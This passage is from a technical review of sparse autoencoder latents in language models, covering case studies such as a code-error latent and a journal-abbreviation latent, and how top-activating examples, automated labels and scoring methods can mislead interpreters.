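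They then looked through corpus passages on which the latent fires. These included array overflows, adding a string to an integer, calling a function with a string instead of an integer, writing to a null pointer (an address where no data can go), and asserting that 1 equals 2. They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of errors in code.

Several of the top examples that Templeton and colleagues print contain code written to fail. One calls a function named `thisFunctionCrashes`, one tries to import `notAValidPythonModule`, and another includes the line `t.hahahaICrash()`. Someone who read only these examples might reasonably have chosen the label "deliberate failures in test code". The misspelt variable counts against that label, because nothing in the function suggests that the mistake is intentional.

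The latent could be tracking "an error message is coming" instead of the error, and the typed-in tests do less to rule this out than they do for the other alternative explanations. The test prompts imitate a session in which a programmer types commands and the computer replies, so an error message is likely to come soon after the mistake. Some of the top examples make this explanation less likely, since they seem to come from ordinary source files, where no reply would follow. A direct test would put the same misspelling in a source file with no commands around it.

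In one of the corpus passages, the latent also fires when a program exits with a nonzero code. This stretches the word "error", because a nonzero code is how a program normally reports that something went wrong, not a mistake by the programmer. "Something fails in code" may be a slightly better description.

Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown that the latent covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds. An inactive latent is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct. These inputs show only what the latent responds to. The researchers tested its effect on the model's output separately, by steering.

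*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later found a similar imbalance in how well SAE directions in another model, Gemma 2, predict whether code is correct. The directions for incorrect code reached an F1 score of 0.821. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most of the code that a direction flags is wrong and the direction flags most of the wrong code. The directions for correct code reached only 0.504. This is some evidence that models represent errors more clearly than correctness, although F1 scores also depend on how much of the code is correct.

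The same approach works for narrower concepts. Templeton and colleagues found another latent, 1M/697189, that fires on the name of a function if the function adds numbers. The simplest alternative explanation is that the latent responds to a nearby plus sign. To test this, they wrote two programs that differ in a single name. Both define `foo`, which adds, and `goo`, which multiplies, but a third function, `bar`, calls `foo` in the first program and `goo` in the second. The latent fires on `bar` only in the first program. Both programs contain the same plus sign, and `bar` itself contains none, so the latent must depend on what the function does.

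### An abbreviation for a journal

The third discovery started from two measurements that seemed to conflict. Bricken and colleagues had trained a second one-layer model that differed from the first only in its random starting weights. They matched each latent in the first model with the latent in the second whose activity was most similar. The activity of one pair had a correlation of 0.98, so the two latents fired on almost exactly the same tokens. But their effects on the scores of possible next tokens were negatively correlated. It looked as if the two models had learned to detect the same thing but used it differently.

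Both latents fire on "pone", and occasionally on "pgen" and "pcbi", which are abbreviations for journals from the scientific publisher PLOS ("pone" is *PLOS ONE*). They appear in citations such as "@pone.0082392", where a full stop always follows the abbreviation. When the researchers looked at the individual scores, they found that only the full stop scored high, and it did so in both models. The other tokens' scores were small and looked like noise from interference. A correlation over the whole vocabulary gives thousands of irrelevant tokens as much weight as the one that matters, so the correlation was negative even though the latents do the same job.

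More surprisingly, the latent is active on 0.02% of tokens, or one in 5,000. Its activations fall into two groups by strength, and only the larger group consists purely of abbreviations for PLOS journals. That group must contain at least half of the activations, so these abbreviations make up at least one in 10,000 tokens in the Pile, the model's training corpus.

*The Pile* (2021), the paper that introduced the corpus, reports that PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles, makes up 14.4% of the Pile, and abstracts from PubMed make up another 3.07%. The corpus's strong leaning towards science was therefore already public, but readers could not work out the frequency of a single publisher's abbreviations from those percentages. If nearly all of these abbreviations are in PubMed Central, they make up about one token in 1,400 there. At roughly four characters per token, that is five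 or six in the average article, counting articles from every publisher.

This fact is minor, but it shows what browsing can find. Few people would think to count "pone" in a training corpus. Once a reader notices the word through a latent, a simple text search can confirm or correct the estimate without using the model. The search doesn't settle how much such a latent reveals about the model rather than its data.

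### What made these findings unexpected

Some of the same researchers had already found a base64 neuron in an earlier one-layer model, so base64 itself was not a surprise. But they had not expected a model with 512 neurons in this layer to separate encoded text from other base64. A researcher who trained a probe to detect base64 would probably have put both kinds in the same category and missed the difference. The digit latent was even harder to anticipate, because it depends on how the tokenizer happens to split numbers.

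The code-error latent was unexpected mainly because of its range. The researchers had chosen the subject and typed in the bug themselves, but they did not know that one latent would cover a misspelt variable, a division by zero and a bad argument in several programming languages.

thebasepoint writes that nearly all of the latents that looked like bugs turned out to reflect surprising properties of the model, and calls this capacity for surprise the true test of a new technique. The thread gives no count, however, and a latent that nobody managed to explain would not make a good story. These cases show that a confusing latent can repay investigation, but not how often it does.

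Bricken and colleagues compare the base64 result to an earlier surprise in image models. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in an early layer of Inception v1 that respond when one side of a small area has fine detail and the other side is smooth. A typical top example shows a sharp object, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head, in front of a blurred background. The natural guess is that these neurons detect the edges of objects.

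Contrast cases ruled this out as well, because the neurons also fire on watermark text and on other images where the level of detail changes but no object ends. The researchers then made artificial images with fine stripes on one side and coarse stripes on the other, and rotated them. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full circle. Later layers use these neurons to help find the edges of objects, which explains why the first guess was close. Several other image models have similar neurons.

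Those researchers didn't need an SAE because each detector is a single neuron, which they found by going through the layer systematically. Reading neurons would have worked much less well for base64 in the one-layer language model. The neuron that best matches the letter latent, A/1/2357, correlates with it at only 0.18 and also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

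## How top-activating examples mislead

A label can fit all of a latent's top-activating examples and still describe the latent badly, because those examples are a small and unusual sample. They cover only the strongest activations, in one corpus, with a little text on either side. For example, three base64 latents looked like duplicates, and a latent for code errors could have passed for a typo detector, until researchers tried other inputs.

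### Strong examples can be cleaner than weak ones

Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one in their top examples, and the others appear at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues noticed this in their earlier work, so their blinded rating covered the full range of activations.

SAE latents have the same problem to a lesser degree. When the Arabic-script latent has an activation above 5, the token is in Arabic script 98% of the time. When the latent is barely active, this falls to 25%. Someone reading the top 20 examples would see only the strong activations. The weak ones are still far from random, because Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 25% is about 190 times that rate.

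Interference probably explains part of the difference. Suppose another concept's direction overlaps with the latent's encoder row by 0.1. At strength 10, that concept gives the latent an input of 1, as much as the latent's own concept does at strength 1. To produce an input of 10, it would need a strength of 100. Many overlapping concepts can therefore cause weak activations, but strong ones nearly always come from the latent's own concept. Bricken and colleagues add that a latent whose direction is slightly off would also look inconsistent at weak activations.

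Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, compared strong and weak activations using an odd-one-out test on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model. They showed a person five passages, four of which activated a latent, and asked which one did not. The four came from the same tenth of the latent's activations, ranked by strength. Across 56 latents, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On the strongest activations, they were right 78% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for the weakest tenth but still well above chance.

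The researchers took the test themselves, and the model is tiny by current standards. The test may also understate the problem. If a latent fires 10,000 times in a corpus, its top tenth contains 1,000 examples, but a dashboard that displays 20 covers only the top 0.2%.

In another version of the test, all five passages activated the latent, but one did so more strongly or more weakly than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time. If most latents only registered whether one concept was present, weak and strong examples would look alike and accuracy would be close to chance, which is 20%. Accuracy fell to about 13% when the model had to find one strong example among weak ones, perhaps because the weak examples were so varied that the strong one looked like the most typical of the group.

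### The corpus shapes the reading

The best-known warning about top examples predates SAEs for language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model and looked at the ten sentences from each corpus that activated a given neuron most. Neuron 221 gave these results in three of them:

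| Corpus | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket or bag |

Any one of these readings would have seemed convincing on its own. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found it in many neurons. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

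Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 top sets for neurons but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. However, both also found a pattern in 27 of 33 top sets for randomly chosen directions. A consistent theme among a direction's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that direction.

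This happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so changing the corpus changes which neighbours lie farthest out.

SAE latents should be less prone to this illusion. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so it has a top ten in every corpus, even an unrelated one. A latent is off on most text and may have no examples in an unrelated corpus. But if it fires there even weakly, the dashboard will still show its top examples.

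The examples can also omit the input that matters most. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a method that places candidate tokens in short template sentences and measures how strongly a latent responds. For one latent, the strongest token overall was "endforeach", a PHP keyword that closes a loop. It ranked first in five of six templates and second in the other, but it doesn't appear in any of Neuronpedia's examples for that latent.

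It is harder to tell how often a change of corpus would change a latent's label. In the closest test, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had a language model label about 250 latents from each of two models, using the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and computer code, and scored how well each label predicted activity. The scores agreed poorly across corpora. On one of the measures, the ten best-scoring latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than expected by chance, although both corpora contain general web text.

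This is weaker evidence than Bolukbasi and colleagues' result, though it sounds similar. The wording of the labels changed little even when the scores changed. On some measures, the scores agreed as poorly between two random draws from the same corpus as between corpora, so much of the disagreement is probably sampling noise. The corpus had a clearer effect on coverage. In the smaller model, 258 of the sampled latents had at least one example in the Pile but only 215 had one in Wikipedia, so switching to Wikipedia would have left about a sixth of them with no examples to read.

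### Labels that fit the examples but not the latent

Even a good set of examples usually fits several labels, so the reader has to choose how general a label to use. The chosen label is often too broad. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reanalyses labels written by people who had seen each latent's activations. Several different latents are labelled "plural nouns", though the annotators noted that one fires in algebra and another in scientific writing. Someone searching only the labels would take these for copies of the same latent. A label can also be too narrow, as "transport" was for the latent that fires on through-holes in repair instructions as well.

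A more serious mistake is to name a topic when the latent tracks particular words. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) includes a latent that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and does not fire on French. The label "living rooms" would fit the English examples but wrongly suggest that the latent represents living rooms in any language.

The same confusion affects much more ambitious labels. Several research groups have reported latents for reasoning, usually chosen because they are more active on worked solutions than on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain words like "wait" and "therefore" far more often. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the words alone could explain the activity. They chose the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text, found the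 tokens that activated each one most, and inserted a few of those tokens into text without any reasoning.

Inserting a few words made between 45% and 90% of the latents significantly more active across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. These figures include small effects. In the 14 main combinations, the share with a large effect ranged from 23% to 66%, which is still a lot for such a small change to the text.

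The remaining latents went through a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, generated a hypothesis about what each latent responded to, then tried to show that the latent didn't respond to reasoning itself. It wrote passages that contained no reasoning but were meant to activate the latent, and it paraphrased real reasoning to keep the latent inactive. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. None of the 248 latents tested this way was classified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to a formal style, as in "We are given".

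Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself encourages SAEs to learn such cues. Suppose that every reasoning passage has a cue, such as the word "wait", that adds strength 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning varies from passage to passage and adds 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. Together, these 100 small parts are as long as the cue, because $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$. If all these directions are at right angles and the dictionary has a latent for each, the L1 penalty lowers every activity by $\lambda/2$, stopping at zero. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the cue's latent keeps an activity of 0.85 and all the others are off, so the SAE represents the word "wait" but loses the other half of the signal.

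The experiment is strong evidence against using a latent's top-activating passages to conclude that it represents reasoning, but weaker evidence that models have no representation of reasoning. Ten rounds of searching for exceptions is a demanding test, and latents with good labels might fail it too. Ma and colleagues also allow that a latent could combine a verbal cue with some aspect of reasoning, or that many latents could represent reasoning together.

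### Absorption

Top examples contain only text on which a latent fires, so they can't show the cases it misses. Some of these misses are systematic. In absorption, a latent for a general concept stays off in certain cases because a more specific latent represents the concept instead.

Chanin and colleagues asked a model for the first letter of a word, a task with a known right answer, and looked for latents that corresponded to each letter. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and fired on most S words, but not on "short". The dictionary had a separate latent for "short", whose decoder direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. The reconstruction therefore still contained information about the first letter, even though the "starts with S" latent was off.

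Training rewards this for the same reason it rewards feature splitting. One latent pointing halfway between two directions can reconstruct their sum with a lower sparsity penalty than two separate latents can. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $t$. The word "snake" then gives the activation $s$, and "short" gives $s + t$. If the "short" latent points halfway between $s$ and $t$, it can reconstruct $s + t$ alone.

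The first-letter latent must now stay off for "short", which it can do if its encoder row is $s - t$. The dot product of this row with the activation is 1 for "snake" and 0 for "short". Splitting is easier to notice because the general latent breaks up into specific ones. After absorption, the general latent still exists and its top examples look perfect, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that it skips "short".

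The Arabic-script latent has a gap of this kind at the prefix "al-", where another latent fires instead. The tokenizer causes a related gap by splitting some Arabic characters into two tokens. The Arabic-script latent fires only on the second token, and a third latent fires on the first. To find such gaps, a reader has to start from text that contains the concept and check where the latent doesn't fire.

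Chanin and colleagues reported that changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not solve the problem. This matters most for people using a latent as a detector, because the misses are systematic. For example, a detector based on the first-letter latent would miss the word "short" every time.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Some latents, which researchers call dense, fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. Their top examples are close to useless. In a corpus of 3.1 million tokens, a latent that fires on 30% of them has about 930,000 activations, so the top 20 can't represent such a large and varied group.

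Dense latents reflect a signal that is in the model's activations before any SAE is trained on them, so readers can't dismiss them as a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

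Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents into six classes:

| Class | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is current in a particular text |
| Nullspace | For some of them, how uncertain the model is about the next token |
| Alphabet | The first letter of tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses |
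| Meaningful-word | Part of speech |
| PCA | The directions in which activations vary most |

Ordinary browsing can easily miss position and alphabet latents. A position latent depends on how far the token is from some boundary, and a dashboard that shows only a few words of a passage may cut off that boundary. An alphabet latent is hard to interpret from its examples but obvious from the words it promotes. Of the 100 tokens that one of these latents affects most, 98 begin with R.

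The usual practice of collecting top examples from many different documents would make a context-binding latent's examples look unrelated, because what the latent distinguishes seems to change from one text to another. These latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. In one text, a pair seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference.

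To check this, Sun and colleagues pushed the model towards one latent in a pair at a time and let it continue a text. A language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, it found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the latents track the current topic, although Sun and colleagues could not rule out a fixed meaning too abstract for anyone to recognise.

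### Concepts spread over several latents

If you read latents one at a time, you assume that each concept has its own latent. This is doubtful for continuous or cyclical quantities such as dates, colours and sizes. A model may represent these as positions along a curve, which an SAE can reconstruct in two different ways.

Suppose that a model places the twelve months evenly around a circle, 30 degrees apart. Four latents are enough to rebuild every point on it, with decoder directions pointing at January, April, July and October. February is then 0.87 of the January direction plus 0.5 of the April direction. The first latent has the following activity:

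| Month | Activity of the "January" latent |
|---|---|
| January | 1 |
| December, February | 0.87 |
| November, March | 0.5 |
| All others | 0 |

If a latent is one of four coordinates for the time of year and its activation peaks in January, all of its top 20 examples in a large corpus would be about January. A reader would naturally but wrongly label it "January".

The SAE could also learn twelve latents, one for each month. Every label would be right, but no latent would show that the model has arranged the months in a circle. In practice, SAEs tend to mix the two solutions, with some latents covering a broad stretch of the curve and others a small piece. A reader has to examine a group of latents together to see the shape, and the top examples of one latent don't show which others belong to the group.

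Simpler concepts can also be split across latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe "sharding", in which several latents add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE trained on the small model Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. The first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only 7 tokens in common. When the researchers added each direction to the model's activations in places where neither latent was active, the effects on its predictions were almost the same (a cosine similarity of 0.94). Someone reading only the top examples would probably label the latents as two separate grammatical concepts, although their similar effects suggest that they represent one.

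### How far strong activations make up for this

A reasonable defence of relying on top examples is that strong activations matter most to the model's output. If a latent responds to one concept when strongly active, its weak activations on other text may do little harm. In a one-layer model, the link between a latent's activation and its effect follows almost directly from the equations. The latent adds $z_i d_i$ to the reconstruction, so doubling its activation doubles its direct effect on the next-token scores, apart from a rescaling step. For the Arabic-script latent, Bricken and colleagues weighted each activation by its strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text.

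They say that no conclusive argument extends this to larger models, where later layers can respond to a small change in complicated ways. Weak activations can also add up. If a latent fires 1,000 times at strength 1 and 50 times at strength 10, the weak activations contribute twice as much in total, so it is worth checking the activity histogram before dismissing them.

The defence also compares strong and weak activations of the same latent, so it does not imply that the most influential latents are the easiest to read. Zhang and Wang tested whether they are in more than 600 SAEs by giving a language model a latent's label and asking it to rank three passages by activity. The model ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents that contributed most to total activity, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. By this measure,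 the dominant latents were slightly less clear than the others.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked SAE latents in GPT-2 and several other models by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In these models, a single direction accounts for nearly all the variation in the activations, and each SAE reconstructs it from a different set of latents. Removing one of these latents hurts predictions a lot, but its label may only reflect how that SAE happened to be trained.

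This result depends on the model and the training method, so the defence is safer for some dictionaries than for others. In the two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred. In GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

It also addresses only the problem of mixed weak activations. The "living room" latent activates most strongly on the phrase that suggests the wrong label, and the first-letter latent does not activate on "short" at all.

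## Testing a label against new text

A label nearly always fits the examples it came from, so it needs to be tested on other text. This means working out what the label implies about new text, then running that text through the model and the SAE. For example, a latent labeled "living rooms" should fire on a French sentence about a living room, and a latent labeled "starts with S" should fire on "short". Neither latent does, and reading more top examples would not have shown this.

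### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can be wrong in two directions, so a test needs two numbers:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept present} \mid \text{latent active})$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{latent active} \mid \text{concept present})$$

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the example of a latent that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose that a corpus contains "stop" 1,000 times, 60 of them after "don't" and 40 after "won't", and that the latent fires on exactly those 100. Three labels then give these results:

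| Label | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 100% (100 of 100) | 10% (100 of 1,000) |
| "Stop" after "don't" | 60% (60 of 100) | 100% (60 of 60) |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 100% |

A label that is too broad has perfect specificity but poor sensitivity, and one that is too narrow has the reverse. Low sensitivity can also come from a problem with the latent, as when absorption keeps it from firing on text that the label correctly covers.

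To measure specificity, a researcher collects text on which the latent is active and checks whether it contains the concept. To measure sensitivity, the researcher has to find text containing the concept by some means other than the latent, then check whether the latent fires on it.

In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent for a latent is the share of text lacking the concept that leaves the latent off. That share is close to 100% for almost any latent, because latents are off nearly all the time, so it would be a useless test of a label.

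### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues measured specificity most carefully for their Arabic-script latent. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, about 620 times the base rate. That 81% is an overall figure, and the share ranges from 25% at the weakest activity to 98% above an activity of 5.

Specificity (whether a latent fires only on text that fits its label) matters more than sensitivity (whether it fires on all such text) for checking whether the latent is polysemantic. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things would fail on specificity. If a latent fires only in one rare context, it can't be polysemantic in this usual way.

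To check millions of tokens, they needed a formula that could stand in for a human judge. They call such a formula a proxy. It is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a string $s$ is within the concept with how probable it is in the corpus as a whole:

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{concept})}{P(s)}$$

A positive score means that the string is more typical of the concept than of ordinary text. For Arabic script, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s) / P(\text{Arabic})$. The researchers set the numerator to 1 if every character in the string belongs to an Arabic block of Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, and to $10^{-10}$ otherwise. With $P(\text{Arabic})$ at 0.13%, a wholly Arabic string scores about 6.6 in natural logarithms and any other string about −16.4. A latent may respond to the text before a token as well as to the token itself,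 so the researchers score every stretch of text that ends at the token and keep the highest score.

Over 40 million tokens, the latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with this proxy. Low specificity or low sensitivity reduces the correlation. For two rare on-off signals, the correlation is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the latent's activity has many levels, not just on and off. Some of the misses have known causes, such as the prefix "al-" and characters that the tokenizer splits in two.

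The same researchers built a proxy for DNA by treating it as a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability ¼. If the token "CAT" makes up one token in 100,000, its likelihood ratio is (1/64) ÷ (1/100,000), or about 1,560. Its score, the natural log of that ratio, would be 7.4, even though the word usually refers to an animal. The researchers therefore score at least two tokens at a time. The proxy also misses DNA sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters. The latent fires on these, so a naive count would wrongly record these activations as errors.

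A proxy of this kind needs a formula for $P(s \mid \text{concept})$, and most concepts have none. Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64 are exceptions because each has its own set of characters. Bricken and colleagues give text about fantasy games as an example that would be hard to model. It has no character set of its own, and its typical words also appear in film reviews and history books. For such concepts, a person or a language model has to judge whether the text fits the label.

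### How language models write and score labels

In automated interpretation, one language model, the explainer, writes a label for a latent, and a scorer, which may be the same model, uses the label to make predictions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used version. The explainer receives 32-token passages on which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short description. Only the scorer receives passages on which the latent does not fire, which it uses to test the label.

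A label's accuracy also depends on which examples the explainer sees. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the explainer saw only top examples and wrote a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When it saw a random sample of activations, its label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy on one test rose from 74% to 93%. But for a latent whose top examples describe food and leftovers, the random sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%, compared with 89% for the label from the top examples. On average, sampling across the range of activations did slightly better than using only the top examples.

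Three scoring methods are common:

| Method | The scorer's task | What earns a high score | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's activity on every token; the score is the correlation with the true activity | Pointing to the right tokens | A label that is too broad can still do well |
| Detection | Say which passages activate the latent | Recognising the right kind of passage | Whether the label names the right token |
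| Fuzzing | Say which passages have the active tokens correctly marked | Recognising the right tokens | Whether the label also covers text on which the latent is off |

Suppose a latent fires on the words "tight end", a position in American football. The label "American football" would do well on detection, because few random passages are about football. It would do worse on fuzzing, where the scorer might wrongly accept a passage with the team's name marked. Using both methods helps show why a label fails.

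Simulation is the oldest of the three methods and the most expensive. EleutherAI estimated that, at July 2024 prices for GPT-4o mini, scoring a million latents would cost $4,700 by simulation with five examples per latent, compared with $125 by detection or fuzzing.

In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random labels scored 0.51, and chance is 0.5. Both models are old, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that cheap automated labels carry information about typical latents, but that many of the labels are poor. They don't show whether the model learned the concept a label describes, since latents from untrained networks can also score well.

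### Why a high score can mean little

Even with a better scorer, detection can give a high score to a label with low sensitivity. Take the label "the word 'stop'" from the earlier example, whose true sensitivity is 10%. Suppose that one random passage in 500 contains "stop", and that the test uses 100 active and 100 random inactive passages, as Paulo and colleagues' tests did. All 100 active passages fit the label. On average, 0.2 of the inactive passages also contain "stop" and are wrongly classified as active, so the label's expected accuracy is 99.9%.

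Paulo and colleagues note that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so random inactive passages are too varied to show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in one context. Larger dictionaries make this problem worse because they have more latents that differ only in the context they respond to. The test therefore needs inactive passages that resemble the active ones. EleutherAI suggests using passages that activate another latent with a similar decoder direction.

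A different formula for the score solves a smaller problem. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) has a judge apply each label to four active and four inactive passages. If the label fits a share $r^+$ of the active passages and correctly excludes a share $r^-$ of the inactive ones, its score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2\, r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A label such as "text" fits every passage, so $r^+ = 1$ and $r^- = 0$. The harmonic mean of the two is zero, although plain accuracy would be 50%. The formula therefore penalises labels that fit everything, but the label "stop" would still get a perfect score if none of the four inactive passages contained the word.

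A scorer can also do well on the test by using the layout of the passages instead of the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents in GPT-2 small. Each active passage is a 17-token window centered on the strongest activation, which is therefore always at the ninth token. A simple rule that uses this layout but not the label reached an accuracy of 96.9%, averaged over correctly and incorrectly marked passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models that were given the labels. A high score on this data is therefore poor evidence for a label. The ranking of latents by score may still be sound, since the paper did not find that the layout changes it.

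Van der Ben and colleagues report that choices in how researchers set up the whole procedure account for most of the variance in scores, so a small difference between scores from two set-ups should carry little weight.

**DECODE.** Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked how often labels fail and whether the label or the latent is to blame. They took an SAE with 16,384 latents from Gemma 2 9B, collected labels from three language models for each latent, and scored every label in three ways. Three interpretability researchers then used a visual tool to sort latents into five groups:

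- **Well explained:** the labels match the pattern in the examples.
- **Missed syntax:** the labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- **Missed context:** the labels omit a shared topic, field or tone.
- **Noisy activation:** the examples have no coherent pattern.
- **Incoherent splitting:** two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary point.

Each researcher classified about 90 to 110 latents by hand, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest of the dictionary. By this count, 45% to 51% of the latents were well explained and 43% to 46% were noisy. If these estimates are right, most failures come from noisy latents, which a better explainer could not fix.

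The scores were bad at identifying these noisy latents. A rule based only on the scores and the similarity of decoder directions identified 10% of them and classed 58% as well explained. The three researchers identified between 67% and 87%, including the classifier's contribution.

These percentages are uncertain. One of the paper's authors, who consulted Claude Opus 4.8, provided reference answers for 233 latents. On those latents, the classifier's judgements scored only 0.23 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while judgements made by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65. The reference latents were unusually difficult, so the classifier may do better on others, but "about half are well explained" is a rough estimate for one dictionary. The finding that scores miss many noisy latents is more reliable because the gap is so large.

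In one pair of latents, the first fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second fires only on "state". Each has a reasonable label, and readers can see the odd split only by comparing the two latents, not by scoring either one alone.

### Measuring sensitivity without a label

If a latent fails to fire on text that fits its label, the label may be too broad or the latent may be unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these explanations by leaving out the label. Their method has four steps:

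1. Collect 15 short passages on which the latent fires: the ten strongest, and five more drawn with a preference for strong activations.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1 mini and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Record the share on which the latent fires.

In early trials, adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. The researchers attribute this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

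In a test of an SAE with about a million latents from Gemma 2 2B, most latents had high sensitivity, but some with high-scoring labels did not. Of 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Ten texts per latent is a small sample, but chance alone does not explain the result. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the texts were independent, only about two would be expected to fire on half or fewer.

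Some generated texts may have failed to activate a latent because GPT-4.1 mini didn't express the right concept. The researchers checked this with a blinded comparison, using only latents with high label scores. Annotators saw a latent's examples next to a new passage, without knowing where the passage came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. This is good evidence that poorly matched texts don't explain the failures, although people may overlook a subtle property that the latent responds to.

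The result covers a favourable selection of latents, 2,061 of the 10,000 drawn from the dictionary. The researchers excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding passage was shortened. The excluded latents are rarer or depend on longer contexts, and the study doesn't show how sensitive they are.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. The decline also appeared across seven types of SAE. Anyone who browses a large dictionary for finer distinctions can therefore expect more latents that cover only part of their apparent concept.

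### Latents that drop out when the wording changes

A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ latents with the highest scores, so a latent can switch off because other latents now score higher. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) measured this by paraphrasing texts on which a latent was active and checking whether it stayed active. One GPT-2 latent ranked 128th on the original text when $k$ was 128, only 0.022 above the cutoff. It fell to 155th on a paraphrase and was no longer active.

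Average sensitivity fell most for the less common latents, from 0.645 to 0.497 as the researchers raised $k$ from 32 to 128. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so the less reliable SAEs would have scored better on the usual measure of quality. Dictionary size made little difference, although the largest dictionary in this comparison had only 12,288 latents.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, with higher average sensitivity in SAEs where more latents were active at once. The results need not conflict, because the studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues generated new texts instead of rewording old ones, and averaged over all the latents that passed their filters. Huang and colleagues' result concerns latents active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. They call these latents "rare", but the Arabic-script latent would fall below that range.

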